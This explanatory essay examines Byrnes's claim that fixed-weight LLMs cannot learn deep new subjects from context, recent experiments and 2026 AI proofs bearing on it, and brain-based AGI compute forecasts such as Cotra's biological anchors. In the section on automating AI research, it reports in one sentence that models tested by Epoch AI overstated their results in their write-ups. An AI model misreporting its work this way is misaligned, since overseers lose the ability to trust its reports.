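Byrnes accepts that a fixed LLM can learn on a small scale. In 2022, Johannes von Oswald and colleagues showed that a transformer's layers can carry out a few steps of learning within a forward pass. So he thinks a fixed LLM might match a sealed building full of human geniuses for about a minute, but not for 100 years, because in that time the people would produce whole new sciences.

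Some researchers say they have trained transformers to imitate learning by showing them records of other systems as they improved. Byrnes thinks those transformers picked up good moves from the original systems without learning how to learn. He suggests testing this by stopping the records well before the original system has finished improving and seeing whether the transformer overtakes it. A commenter offered a graph as proof that one transformer had. Byrnes pointed out that this transformer had probably seen far more of the original system's training than the graph covered, and the commenter conceded the point. Another commenter trained a small recurrent network to imitate a simple rule for choosing between slot machines. After training on runs of 50 steps, it kept going correctly to 100. That is a success, but the rule only requires keeping a few running totals, which is much simpler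 than learning a science.

Today's LLMs are also trained with reinforcement learning, so an argument about imitation learning alone would miss much of how they work. Byrnes believes the same limit applies however the fixed weights were trained. One commenter argued that this makes his argument one about transformers, whose fixed number of layers limits how many learning steps they can fit into a single forward pass. Byrnes says his argument is narrow, and he doesn't conclude from it that LLMs can't reach superintelligence.

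### A model that has never heard of a matrix

His best-known illustration is a thought experiment in which an LLM's training text contains nothing related to linear algebra, but its context window contains linear algebra textbooks. The test is whether the LLM can answer hard questions that the books don't answer and develop the subject further.

Byrnes firmly predicts that a model can't learn linear algebra from a book while its weights stay fixed. The concepts in linear algebra depend on each other. An eigenvector, for example, is a vector that a matrix stretches or shrinks without turning, which means nothing to someone who doesn't know what a matrix does to a vector. The model has one forward pass to make enough sense of all this to write a useful token. For the next token it starts again with the same weights, and the book is as unintelligible as before. A student would also be lost on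 her first day, but after a few weeks the sentences would begin to mean something. If she sent her notes back to that first day, they wouldn't help much, because her earlier self would still have to do the learning.

A commenter agreed that LLMs of the time would fail, but thought bigger and better-trained ones might not. The commenter argued that written tokens let a model take many more steps than its layers allow. It could write itself an explanation of what a matrix does, then build on that in the next sentence. Byrnes answered that the textbooks already contain such explanations. In his view, the model's own text just makes the textbook longer, and each new token still has to come from a single pass over all of it.

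The commenter also argued that the keys and values a model stores for earlier tokens can serve the same purpose as updated weights. After a good explanation of matrices, the vectors stored at its final full stop might hold a compact version of the idea, which later tokens could use immediately. The formula for $W$ shows that this is possible in principle, but anything the model first represents in a high layer can reach the lower layers only as text.

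The disagreement is about how much understanding a piece of text can give a network in its first few layers. Byrnes has to make the very strong claim that no possible text would be good enough, including text that a model learned to write for its own use. The commenter suggests that reinforcement learning could teach a model to find analogies that suit it and to notice when an explanation isn't working. This is plausible, but nobody has shown it working for anything as deep as linear algebra. Astra can follow ten links in a chain of facts within one pass, which suggests that late-2026 models have a fair amount of capacity in a single pass, though those links didn't require any new concepts.

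The commenter's last reply, the most important for forecasting, is that AI research may not require many new concepts that build on one another. The training text already covers statistics, computer science and deep learning, and these fields still offer plenty of easy improvements. LLMs could then automate AI research, and perhaps find a better way to learn, without passing Byrnes's test. Patel finds it very implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would discover the algorithm for AGI, which people have sought for most of a century. But a researcher can discover how an ability works without having it, just as people can design aircraft without being able to fly.

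### Two experiments that come close

Nobody had run the linear algebra experiment when Byrnes described it, and nobody seems to have published an attempt since. But two teams have built models with deliberate gaps in their knowledge.

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (April 2026) described a model with 13 billion parameters trained on English text published before 1931. To test whether such models could learn to program, they put example Python functions in the context and asked for new ones, allowing 100 attempts at each problem. Every correct answer was either a one-line program or a small change to one of the examples. For instance, given a function that shifted each letter five places forward in the alphabet, the model wrote its inverse by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Scores rose slowly but steadily with model size. This improvement could be the beginning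 of what the commenter expects, or just better copying.

In August, Li, Zeller and colleagues (2026) came closer to Byrnes's design in *LittleLearner*. They filtered web text down to what American children learn by the end of fifth grade, at about age 11, and trained a model with 5 billion weights on it. Asked about Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment in quantum physics, the model said it was a cat with two faces. They then gave it mathematics problems from higher grades, with three worked solutions for each type. The solutions helped a little with elementary mathematics but not with anything harder, and explanations made no difference.

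Byrnes could reasonably count this in his favour. However, changing the weights barely helped either. Li and colleagues also trained the model with reinforcement learning, and it gained no more from a mixture that included harder problems than from elementary problems alone. A model of the same size that had learned from unfiltered text improved much more. If the important difference were between weights and context, training should have succeeded where examples in the context failed. Longer training might have succeeded, and Li and colleagues warn that learning from context may be weaker in a model this small. The model was also given only three worked solutions, which is much less than a textbook.

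Other results show that a fixed network can do more with new material than Byrnes's picture of unintelligible pages suggests. For *In-Context Algebra* (2025), Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues trained transformers on arithmetic in which the symbols changed meaning from one sequence to the next, so the networks had to work out each symbol's meaning from the surrounding examples. The networks became very accurate, but they had practised this kind of puzzle throughout training, so the general idea was already in their weights and only the symbols' meanings were new.

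Context can even work better than weights. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025), co-authored by McClelland, one of the founders of complementary learning systems theory, notes that LLMs often can't reverse a new fact learned through further training. A model trained on "A is the mother of B" may not be able to say who B's mother is. The paper reports that models can sometimes draw such conclusions better when they read the fact in their context. But these were new facts about familiar kinds of thing, which is also what Tse's rats learned so quickly.

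### Putting experience into the weights

Engineers don't have to leave the weights fixed. A cheap way to adjust them is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps an original weight matrix $W$ and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + BA$$

A matrix with 7,168 rows and columns has about 51 million weights. If $B$ has eight columns and $A$ has eight rows, together they have about 115,000 weights, or 0.2 percent as many. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* compares LoRA to sticky notes in a cookbook, which are fine for changing recipes but can't turn the book into a motorcycle repair manual.

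LoRA normally requires a training run. In February 2026 the Japanese company Sakana AI published Doc-to-LoRA, in which a second network reads a document and produces the extra matrices immediately. The LLM can then use the document after it has left the context window. Like replay in the brain, this moves information from temporary memory into weights. But Sakana trained the second network to reproduce how the LLM behaves when the document is in its context. If an LLM can't understand a linear algebra textbook while reading it, the matrices will only reproduce that poor understanding. Byrnes doesn't count this as the kind of learning he means, which can keep building new ways of thinking on top of earlier ones.

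Google has tried changing the network's design. Its Titans architecture adds a small memory module that updates its own weights in response to surprising input, while the main network stays fixed. Nested Learning, presented in November 2025, uses layers that learn at different speeds, an idea partly inspired by brain waves. The fast layers take in new information and the slow ones protect what the network has already learned. A test model called HOPE outperformed standard transformers on several benchmarks, but it had at most 1.3 billion weights, and Google didn't test whether it could pick up new skills in realistic settings. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that such methods are "probably just making the model forget a little bit less". He says a system that learned as people do would also have to collect its own experience and work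 out what problem it was facing.

Byrnes accepts that an LLM whose software kept training it on its own work would be a true continual learner. He doubts it would get far, because he doesn't think a closed group of LLMs can come up with useful new concepts and train them into their own weights. When a commenter pressed him on this, he replied that time would tell.

A group of LLMs might also make up for slow individual learning. A reader of Patel's essay imagines tens of thousands of copies working at different companies, with the developer regularly training the next model on what they learn. Even if the group needed 1,000 times as much experience as a person to learn a job, it could still learn it sooner. The reader admits that this wouldn't work for skills such as winning a war, because 1,000 copies can't each be sent to fight a different war.

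Forecasts about continual learning vary widely. In a small survey of AI safety researchers published in June 2026, five of the seven who answered one question saw less than a 50 percent chance of widespread continual-learning agents within three years. Four of the six who answered another thought the first transformative AI would probably be a continual learner. On every forecasting question, the highest and lowest answers were 70 percentage points apart. Some of the gap comes from the definition of continual learning, since two people complained that it seemed to rule out models that write down skills for themselves.

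The same ambiguity makes public predictions hard to score. The Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas said in December 2025 that continual learning would probably be solved "in a satisfying way" during 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz predicted that saved skills and context would be enough, and that this would be clear within the year. Patel expects human-level continual learning to take another five to ten years, and Andrej Karpathy has said that the remaining problems, including this one, will take about a decade to solve. As of December 2026, deployed models still have fixed weights in ordinary use, so Douglas will be right only if saved notes count as continual learning. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that AI systems struggled to get better at a complex board game through experience, which is also evidence against Mowshowitz's prediction, though stronger models have come out since.

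### Do the 2026 proofs contain new concepts?

In March Byrnes wrote that mathematicians seemed to agree that LLMs hadn't come up with useful new conceptual frames. That claim became much harder to maintain in the autumn. On 6 October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximate methods is intractable in general. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof contains "a completely new construction".

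AI also proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. The Riemann hypothesis says that all the interesting points where the zeta function equals zero lie on a single line. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis makes the weaker claim that they lie at least a fixed distance from the edge of a strip. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), human experts have worked through this proof, unlike other recent ones, and one mathematician called its implications "staggering".

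A proof of the full Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November. *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) quotes Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, as saying he found it while working with Claude. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines long, written for the proof checker Lean, and has passed several independent checks. Alpöge tried to produce a version for people to read but gave up after more than 250,000 pages, calling it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Nobody can yet tell whether the proof contains a new concept.

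At ten tokens a line, its 17 million lines come to 170 million tokens, enough to fill a million-token context window 170 times. If Claude's weights stayed the same during the work, it built many layers of results on its own earlier writing. Byrnes could answer that Lean makes this easier than it sounds, because a model can use a proven result without understanding the proof.

He can similarly say that the new construction in the Unique Games proof might be a very clever combination of familiar parts. He argues that people can combine familiar things in new ways without learning anything, as when someone pictures a fuzzy pink microphone falling into a stadium full of rabbits. But if combining familiar parts is enough to solve a problem that complexity theorists had failed to solve for over 20 years, it is also enough for a lot of what human mathematicians do, and an inability to form new concepts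 would hold AI back much less than he suggests.

Results from AI research fit Byrnes's view better. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a test in which Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recently published human one they had never seen. In the human method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of that method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, despite experiments costing thousands of dollars, and their write-ups overstated their results. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* reports a similar failure. Given six days and the central question of an unpublished paper, agents did all the engineering but made no substantial progress towards an answer. This test used only two papers.

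However, Epoch's test doesn't cleanly measure the ability to invent concepts. The human method combines two familiar ideas, self-teaching and reinforcement learning, so by Byrnes's standard it may be only a new mixture. Two newer models that knew about the method from their training did better but still didn't match its full gain, so a missing concept can't have been the only obstacle. Epoch also chose a method that had worked, and most human teams would probably fail to match a particular published success with the same budget.

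The ideas were therefore apparently newer where AI succeeded than where it failed, which is the opposite of what a theory based on new concepts would predict. Byrnes's older point that proofs are easy to check explains the pattern better, since testing a new training method takes slow, expensive experiments with noisy results.

Byrnes's opponents can argue that AI has gone well beyond existing human knowledge without the kind of learning he considers essential. He can reply that nobody has shown a network with fixed weights mastering a deep, unfamiliar subject from its context, and that the small experiments so far have gone the way he predicted. His company test would demand much more of that kind of learning than a proof does, because a firm that has been in business for ten years depends on a lot of knowledge that was never in any model's training text.

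## Compute, data and borrowed designs: the record of brain-based forecasts

For decades, forecasters have tried to date AGI by estimating how much computing a brain does and when machines will match it. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec used the retina to estimate that the brain performs about $10^{13}$ operations a second, and he predicted human-level AI for about 2010. Supercomputers passed that speed in the early 2000s, but human-level AI didn't follow. In 2001 the inventor Ray Kurzweil put the brain's speed at $2 \times 10^{16}$ operations a second and expected a $1,000 computer to match it in 2023. The best gaming card on sale that year cost about $1,600 and performed $8.3 \times 10^{13}$ operations a second, about 1/240 of Kurzweil's figure.

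Moravec and Kurzweil counted only the computing needed to run a mind. Later forecasters added the computing needed to train one, which matters far more.

### A lifetime of computing

In 2020 Joe Carlsmith, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, reviewed the evidence on the brain's speed. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022), he concluded that it is probably between $10^{13}$ and $10^{17}$ operations (additions or multiplications) a second. On a high count the brain has $10^{15}$ synapses, each passes on about one signal a second, and each signal amounts to about one operation, which gives about $10^{15}$ operations a second, in the middle of his range.

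A person is a billion seconds old at nearly 32. If that's how long it takes to train a human brain, the training uses

$$10^{15}\ \text{operations per second} \times 10^{9}\ \text{seconds} = 10^{24}\ \text{operations}$$

This is about three times what GPT-3 needed in 2020. GPT-4, which OpenAI trained mostly in 2022, took $2 \times 10^{25}$, or 20 such lifetimes. It wasn't AGI, so a lifetime of computing is not enough with its methods, though it might be with better ones.

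### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra produced the best-known forecast of this kind while she was at Open Philanthropy. Announcing it in *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), she warned that the numbers were "very much in flux". She asked how many operations it would take to train transformative AI with 2020 methods, and used biology to get several answers, or "anchors". Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* (2022) gives these typical values:

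| Anchor | Basis | Operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain growing up to age 32 | $10^{28}$ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within about 17 minutes | $10^{32}$ | 65% for all three networks |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same, feedback within about 12 days | $3 \times 10^{34}$ | |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same, feedback within up to 32 years | $10^{37}$ | |
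| Genome | As many weights as the genome has bytes | $10^{33}$ | 10% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | $10^{41}$ | 10% |

Cotra assigned the remaining 10 percent to the possibility that all the anchors were much too low. She set her lifetime figure far above $10^{24}$ because machines are often less efficient than their natural counterparts, and because $10^{24}$ would have implied that AGI was almost achievable already. For the evolution anchor, she treated every animal as a nematode worm and assumed $10^{20}$ of them, each performing $10^5$ operations a second for $10^{16}$ seconds.

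The neural network anchors combine the brain's computing speed with what researchers knew about training. Bigger networks need more training examples, and the horizon is how much experience makes up one example. The horizon is short for betting on a slot machine, which shows the result at once, and long for starting a company, where it may take ten years to find out whether it worked.

Training becomes affordable when

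$$\text{spending} \times \frac{\text{operations}}{\text{dollar}} \times \text{algorithmic efficiency} \;\geq\; \text{operations needed with 2020 methods}$$

Cotra assumed that the price of computing would halve every two and a half years, and that better algorithms would halve the amount of computing required every two to three years. Her median date for transformative AI was 2052, with a 10 percent chance by 2031 and almost 80 percent by 2100.

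Eliezer Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, rejected the whole approach. He argued that the amount of computing power needed for AGI depends on how much its builders know, and that biology gives only one data point about what evolution needed. Nobody would expect AGI to arrive as soon as engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, the power the brain runs on.

The comparison with power is a little unfair, since extra computing has reliably made AI better. But Yudkowsky is right that the number of operations doesn't determine the algorithm. Cotra accounted for better algorithms by assuming that they steadily reduce the computing required. Yudkowsky answered that so slow a reduction would mean the methods of 2006 could match AlphaGo with only 8 to 16 times as much computing, which he found absurd.

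### What went wrong

In February 2026 Scott Alexander reviewed the forecast in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* He drew on John Crox's comparison of its assumptions with Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025. Cotra and Tom Davidson, who updated the model in 2023, had been about right on spending and chip prices. Their big mistake was to expect algorithms to become only about 1.3 times as efficient each year, when the real figure was 3. Effective compute, the amount of computing multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, therefore grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the predicted 3.6-fold.

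Cotra had written that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. She relied mostly on one study of image recognition, in which the computing needed to match a 2012 network halved every 16 months. She then assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can't optimise directly for something nobody has built. Even the study's unadjusted rate, about 1.7-fold a year, was far too low. Later research found that methods improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching an old image network had become easy.

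A mistake in a growth rate compounds. Alexander describes the distance to AGI as about 12 orders of magnitude of effective compute. At the assumed and actual rates, covering it would take

$$\frac{12}{\log_{10} 3.6} \approx 22\ \text{years} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{12}{\log_{10} 10.7} \approx 12\ \text{years}$$

Cotra's median was later than the first figure implies, partly because she expected growth to slow. Misjudging the brain's computing power by a factor of 1,000 would move the date by only three to five years.

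With the corrected numbers, Davidson's version of the model predicts AGI in 2030. Alexander finds this encouraging for forecasters, since fixing one or two inputs would have made a 2020 model look prescient. But the 2030 date has not been tested yet, and its agreement with what people in the field already expected in early 2026 is only weak support. If AGI does arrive in 2030, the forecast will have been right mostly because of the trends in spending, chips and algorithms, since the brain supplied only the estimate of how much compute AGI would need.

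Cotra's estimate of the compute needed for transformative AI also had a flaw of the kind Yudkowsky had in mind. A reader named David Schneider-Joseph noticed it, and Alexander passed it on in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*. Cotra had estimated that the AI of 2020 was about 300 times less efficient than the brain, based partly on comparisons of dialysis machines with kidneys and of solar panels with leaves. Most of her comparisons have nothing to do with the state of AI in 2020, so they would have produced much the same figure 20 years earlier or later.

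In the discussion on Astral Codex Ten, a reader offered a less flattering explanation for the date. The reader suggested that the 2050s sounded respectable in 2020, and that Cotra would have adjusted other inputs if a better estimate of algorithmic progress had given an earlier date. Alexander replied that she'd had hardly any other study to choose from. The reader pointed out that when Cotra moved her median to 2040 in 2022, she changed several other inputs, so there had been room to adjust. Neither of them can prove their case, but with this many uncertain inputs, it is easy to adjust a model toward a date that sounds respectable.

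### Byrnes's estimate from the same organ

Byrnes also starts from the brain, but his estimate of training compute is about a trillion times smaller than Cotra's medium-horizon one. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he guesses that human-level AGI will need a thousandth of the training compute that LLMs used in 2022. He uses GPT-4 as the reference, so his guess comes to $2 \times 10^{22}$ operations.

He explains part of the reasoning in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). He prefers $10^{14}$ synapses to $10^{15}$, thinks each passes on a signal about once every ten seconds, and counts one operation per signal where Carlsmith allowed up to 100. That gives at most $10^{14}$ operations a second. He believes a programmer who understood the brain's algorithm could perhaps cut this by another factor of 100 by writing it directly for a chip instead of simulating neurons, though he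 says he isn't justifying that factor. His example is an attempt to imitate a Super Nintendo games console perfectly, which needed a chip running about 1,000 times as fast as the console's, whereas rougher imitations had played the same games on ordinary 1990s computers.

Dividing each training estimate by the speed of the machine makes the disagreement easier to see:

| | Cotra, medium horizon | Byrnes |
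|---|---|---|
| Speed of a human-level machine (operations per second) | $10^{16}$ | $10^{14}$ |
| Operations to train it | $3 \times 10^{34}$ | $2 \times 10^{22}$ |
| Training time at that speed | about 100 billion years | about 6 years |

In practice, developers would train on much faster hardware. The two machines' speeds differ by a factor of 100, but their training times differ by a factor of about 15 billion, mostly because Cotra's machine learns like the neural networks of 2020 while Byrnes's learns like a child. Counting synapses more carefully would do almost nothing to resolve this disagreement about learning.

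Byrnes notes that raising a person to age 20 takes about 20 times as much computing as one year of adult work. He cites an estimate that the same ratio for AI might be several hundred million, and he has no great explanation for the gap beyond the algorithms being different. People reach human level within 20 years, so their mortality doesn't explain why machines need so much more computing. This holds even if, as some people suggest, a network the size of a brain ought to train for millions of years and humans stop early because they die.

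Byrnes's low estimate therefore depends on his prediction that somebody will find the brain's algorithm. He admits that researchers might miss an important principle and make up for it with computing power, in which case the first AGI could need thousands of times more.

The single gaming card is best read as a rough estimate. At $8.3 \times 10^{13}$ operations a second, it would need nearly eight years to perform $2 \times 10^{22}$ operations. Byrnes expects researchers to use about ten data-center chips, which could finish in about three weeks at full speed. He first thought an adult brain stores at most 10 gigabytes of information, but raised this limit to 100 after someone reminded him of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books. The new limit exceeds the card's 24 gigabytes of memory, but Byrnes kept his overall estimate. Even if he is wrong by a factor of 100, thousands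 of organisations could afford the hardware.

### A child's words and a model's tokens

By age 12, a child has heard perhaps 100 million words, according to *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap* (2026). DeepSeek-V4 was trained on 33 trillion tokens, which is about 25 trillion words, or 250,000 times as many. This gap would support Byrnes if it existed because children have a better learning algorithm, but the essay argues that most of it has other causes.

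One problem is that the child and the model end up knowing different things. An LLM can program in a dozen languages and answer graduate-level questions about chemistry, which a 12-year-old can't do. Learning a language takes much less text than LLMs are trained on. In the 2023 BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train models on no more than 100 million words, the winners did better on tests of grammar and basic comprehension than some models trained on trillions of words. Much of an LLM's training text therefore goes toward knowledge and skills that the child doesn't have.

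Another reply is that evolution did some of the child's training. The essay cites a 2018 experiment by Rachit Dubey and colleagues, who disguised the objects in a simple video game so that players couldn't recognise things like ladders and monsters. People took over 20 minutes to finish the disguised version, compared with under 2 for the original. Prior knowledge clearly matters a lot, but players learn about ladders in childhood, and the genome's 750 megabytes can't hold much of what an LLM gets from text. Evolution could have supplied a good way of learning and a tendency to notice the right things, but those would be part of the algorithm that Byrnes says AI lacks.

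The child's senses also supply data. A comment under the essay uses an estimate of $10^9$ bits a second, which over 20 years of waking life comes to

$$10^{9}\ \text{bits per second} \times 4 \times 10^{8}\ \text{seconds} = 4 \times 10^{17}\ \text{bits}$$

At 17 bits a token, DeepSeek's text is about $6 \times 10^{14}$ bits, or some 700 times less. Most of the sensory data is repetitive, though, since a room looks much the same from one second to the next. A better objection, from Byrnes, is that vision makes up more than 99 percent of the total, yet people born blind are about as capable as everyone else. The amount of sensory data therefore can't be what makes people learn so efficiently. The kind of data may still matter, because a blind child can pick up a cup, drop it and hear what happens, while an LLM in pretraining can't try anything out.

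Machines can also learn from less data if they do more computing. *Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that beat human scores on a set of Atari games after about two hours of play on each, roughly as much practice as the human testers had. Unlike the testers, the program had no prior experience or evolved instincts to draw on. It used a larger network than earlier programs and trained repeatedly on the same gameplay.

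Byrnes doesn't think such rehearsal closes the gap. When AlphaZero plays millions of games against itself, he counts them all as training, even if a later program could simulate most of them internally. People rehearse too, but they take in little else while replaying a memory. This matters because the essay's forecast is that learning from as little data as people do will mostly take more computing than frontier systems use now. AGI would then be more data-efficient but still need far more computing than a gaming card can provide.

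Driving would be a fairer test. Byrnes says a teenager learns to drive in 30 hours, and that no known general-purpose algorithm could do the same, even after 18 years of virtual worlds, videos and books. The essay's author gives a 60 percent chance that a much larger version of an existing game-playing program could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. That is far less data than self-driving companies use, but hundreds of times more practice than the teenager gets.

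### What AI took from the brain

Engineers have also borrowed designs from brains and psychology. The convolutional network, which dominated image recognition in the 2010s, is the clearest case. Around 1960, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in the cat's visual cortex that respond to edges in particular places, and others that respond to the same edge over a wider area. Kunihiko Fukushima built an artificial network on this pattern in 1980, and Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a similar one to read handwritten digits in 1989.

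Convolutional networks never copied the visual cortex exactly. They apply the same edge detector across the whole picture, whereas Byrnes thinks each patch of visual cortex has to learn its own. In 2020 a Google team showed that a transformer without the convolutional design could recognise images about as well as a convolutional network if it trained on enough pictures.

Temporal-difference learning came from psychology. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed it in the 1980s, partly to explain how animals learn to expect rewards. The learner keeps an estimate $V$ of how much reward will follow from each situation $s$, and corrects it by the error

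$$\delta_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

where $r$ is the reward received and $\gamma$, a number slightly below 1, makes distant rewards count for less. If things turn out better than expected, $\delta$ is positive and the earlier estimate goes up. In the 1990s, researchers realised that Wolfram Schultz's recordings of dopamine neurons in monkeys looked like this error. The cells first fired when juice arrived unexpectedly. Once a light had come to predict the juice, they fired at the light instead. Here an algorithm helped neuroscientists to understand the brain.

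The history of replay is similar. By 1992, Long-Ji Lin had learning programs reuse stored experiences so that they learned more from each one. Wilson and McNaughton published their study of replay in sleeping rats in 1994. DeepMind used Lin's method in its Atari program and in 2015 called it biologically inspired, though that description reflects the company's interest in the brain more than the method's origin.

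The transformer is a neural network, but very little else in its design came from the brain. Google researchers designed it in 2017 while working on translation. Other translation systems already combined attention with recurrence, and the team dropped the recurrence. Other researchers worked out the mathematical link to the hippocampus only afterwards.

### Which of these were predictions?

Resemblances between AI systems and brains are easy to find afterwards and are little help in predicting what comes next. A success counts as a forecast only if somebody named the feature beforehand and said that AI would need it.

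The bet on neural networks passes this test. Geoffrey Hinton and a few others worked on them for decades while most AI researchers preferred other methods, and one of their main reasons was that the brain learns with a network of neurons. Their prediction was correct but very general, and it fits Sutton's bitter lesson just as well. Fukushima's design partly passes. He based it on the visual cortex 32 years before a convolutional network won the ImageNet image-recognition contest and set off the deep learning boom, but transformers later showed that AI could do without it. Temporal-difference learning and replay don't count as predictions from neuroscience, because researchers found or understood the brain evidence only afterwards. The transformer, the most important design of all, went against what evidence from the brain seemed to favor.

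Lists of borrowed designs also tend to omit the failures. Hinton's 2017 capsule networks drew on the columns of the cortex but never replaced ordinary networks, and the brain-inspired modules in the Hierarchical Reasoning Model added little. Without a count of such attempts, there is no way to estimate how often copying the brain works.

Byrnes has said in advance where in the brain the algorithm is, roughly how little computing it will need, and that LLMs won't reach AGI first. If a small team trains a human-level system on ten chips with an algorithm recognisably like the cortex's, he will clearly have predicted the resemblance. If an LLM passes his company test first, he will have been wrong about the form AGI takes, regardless of how much computing the brain does.
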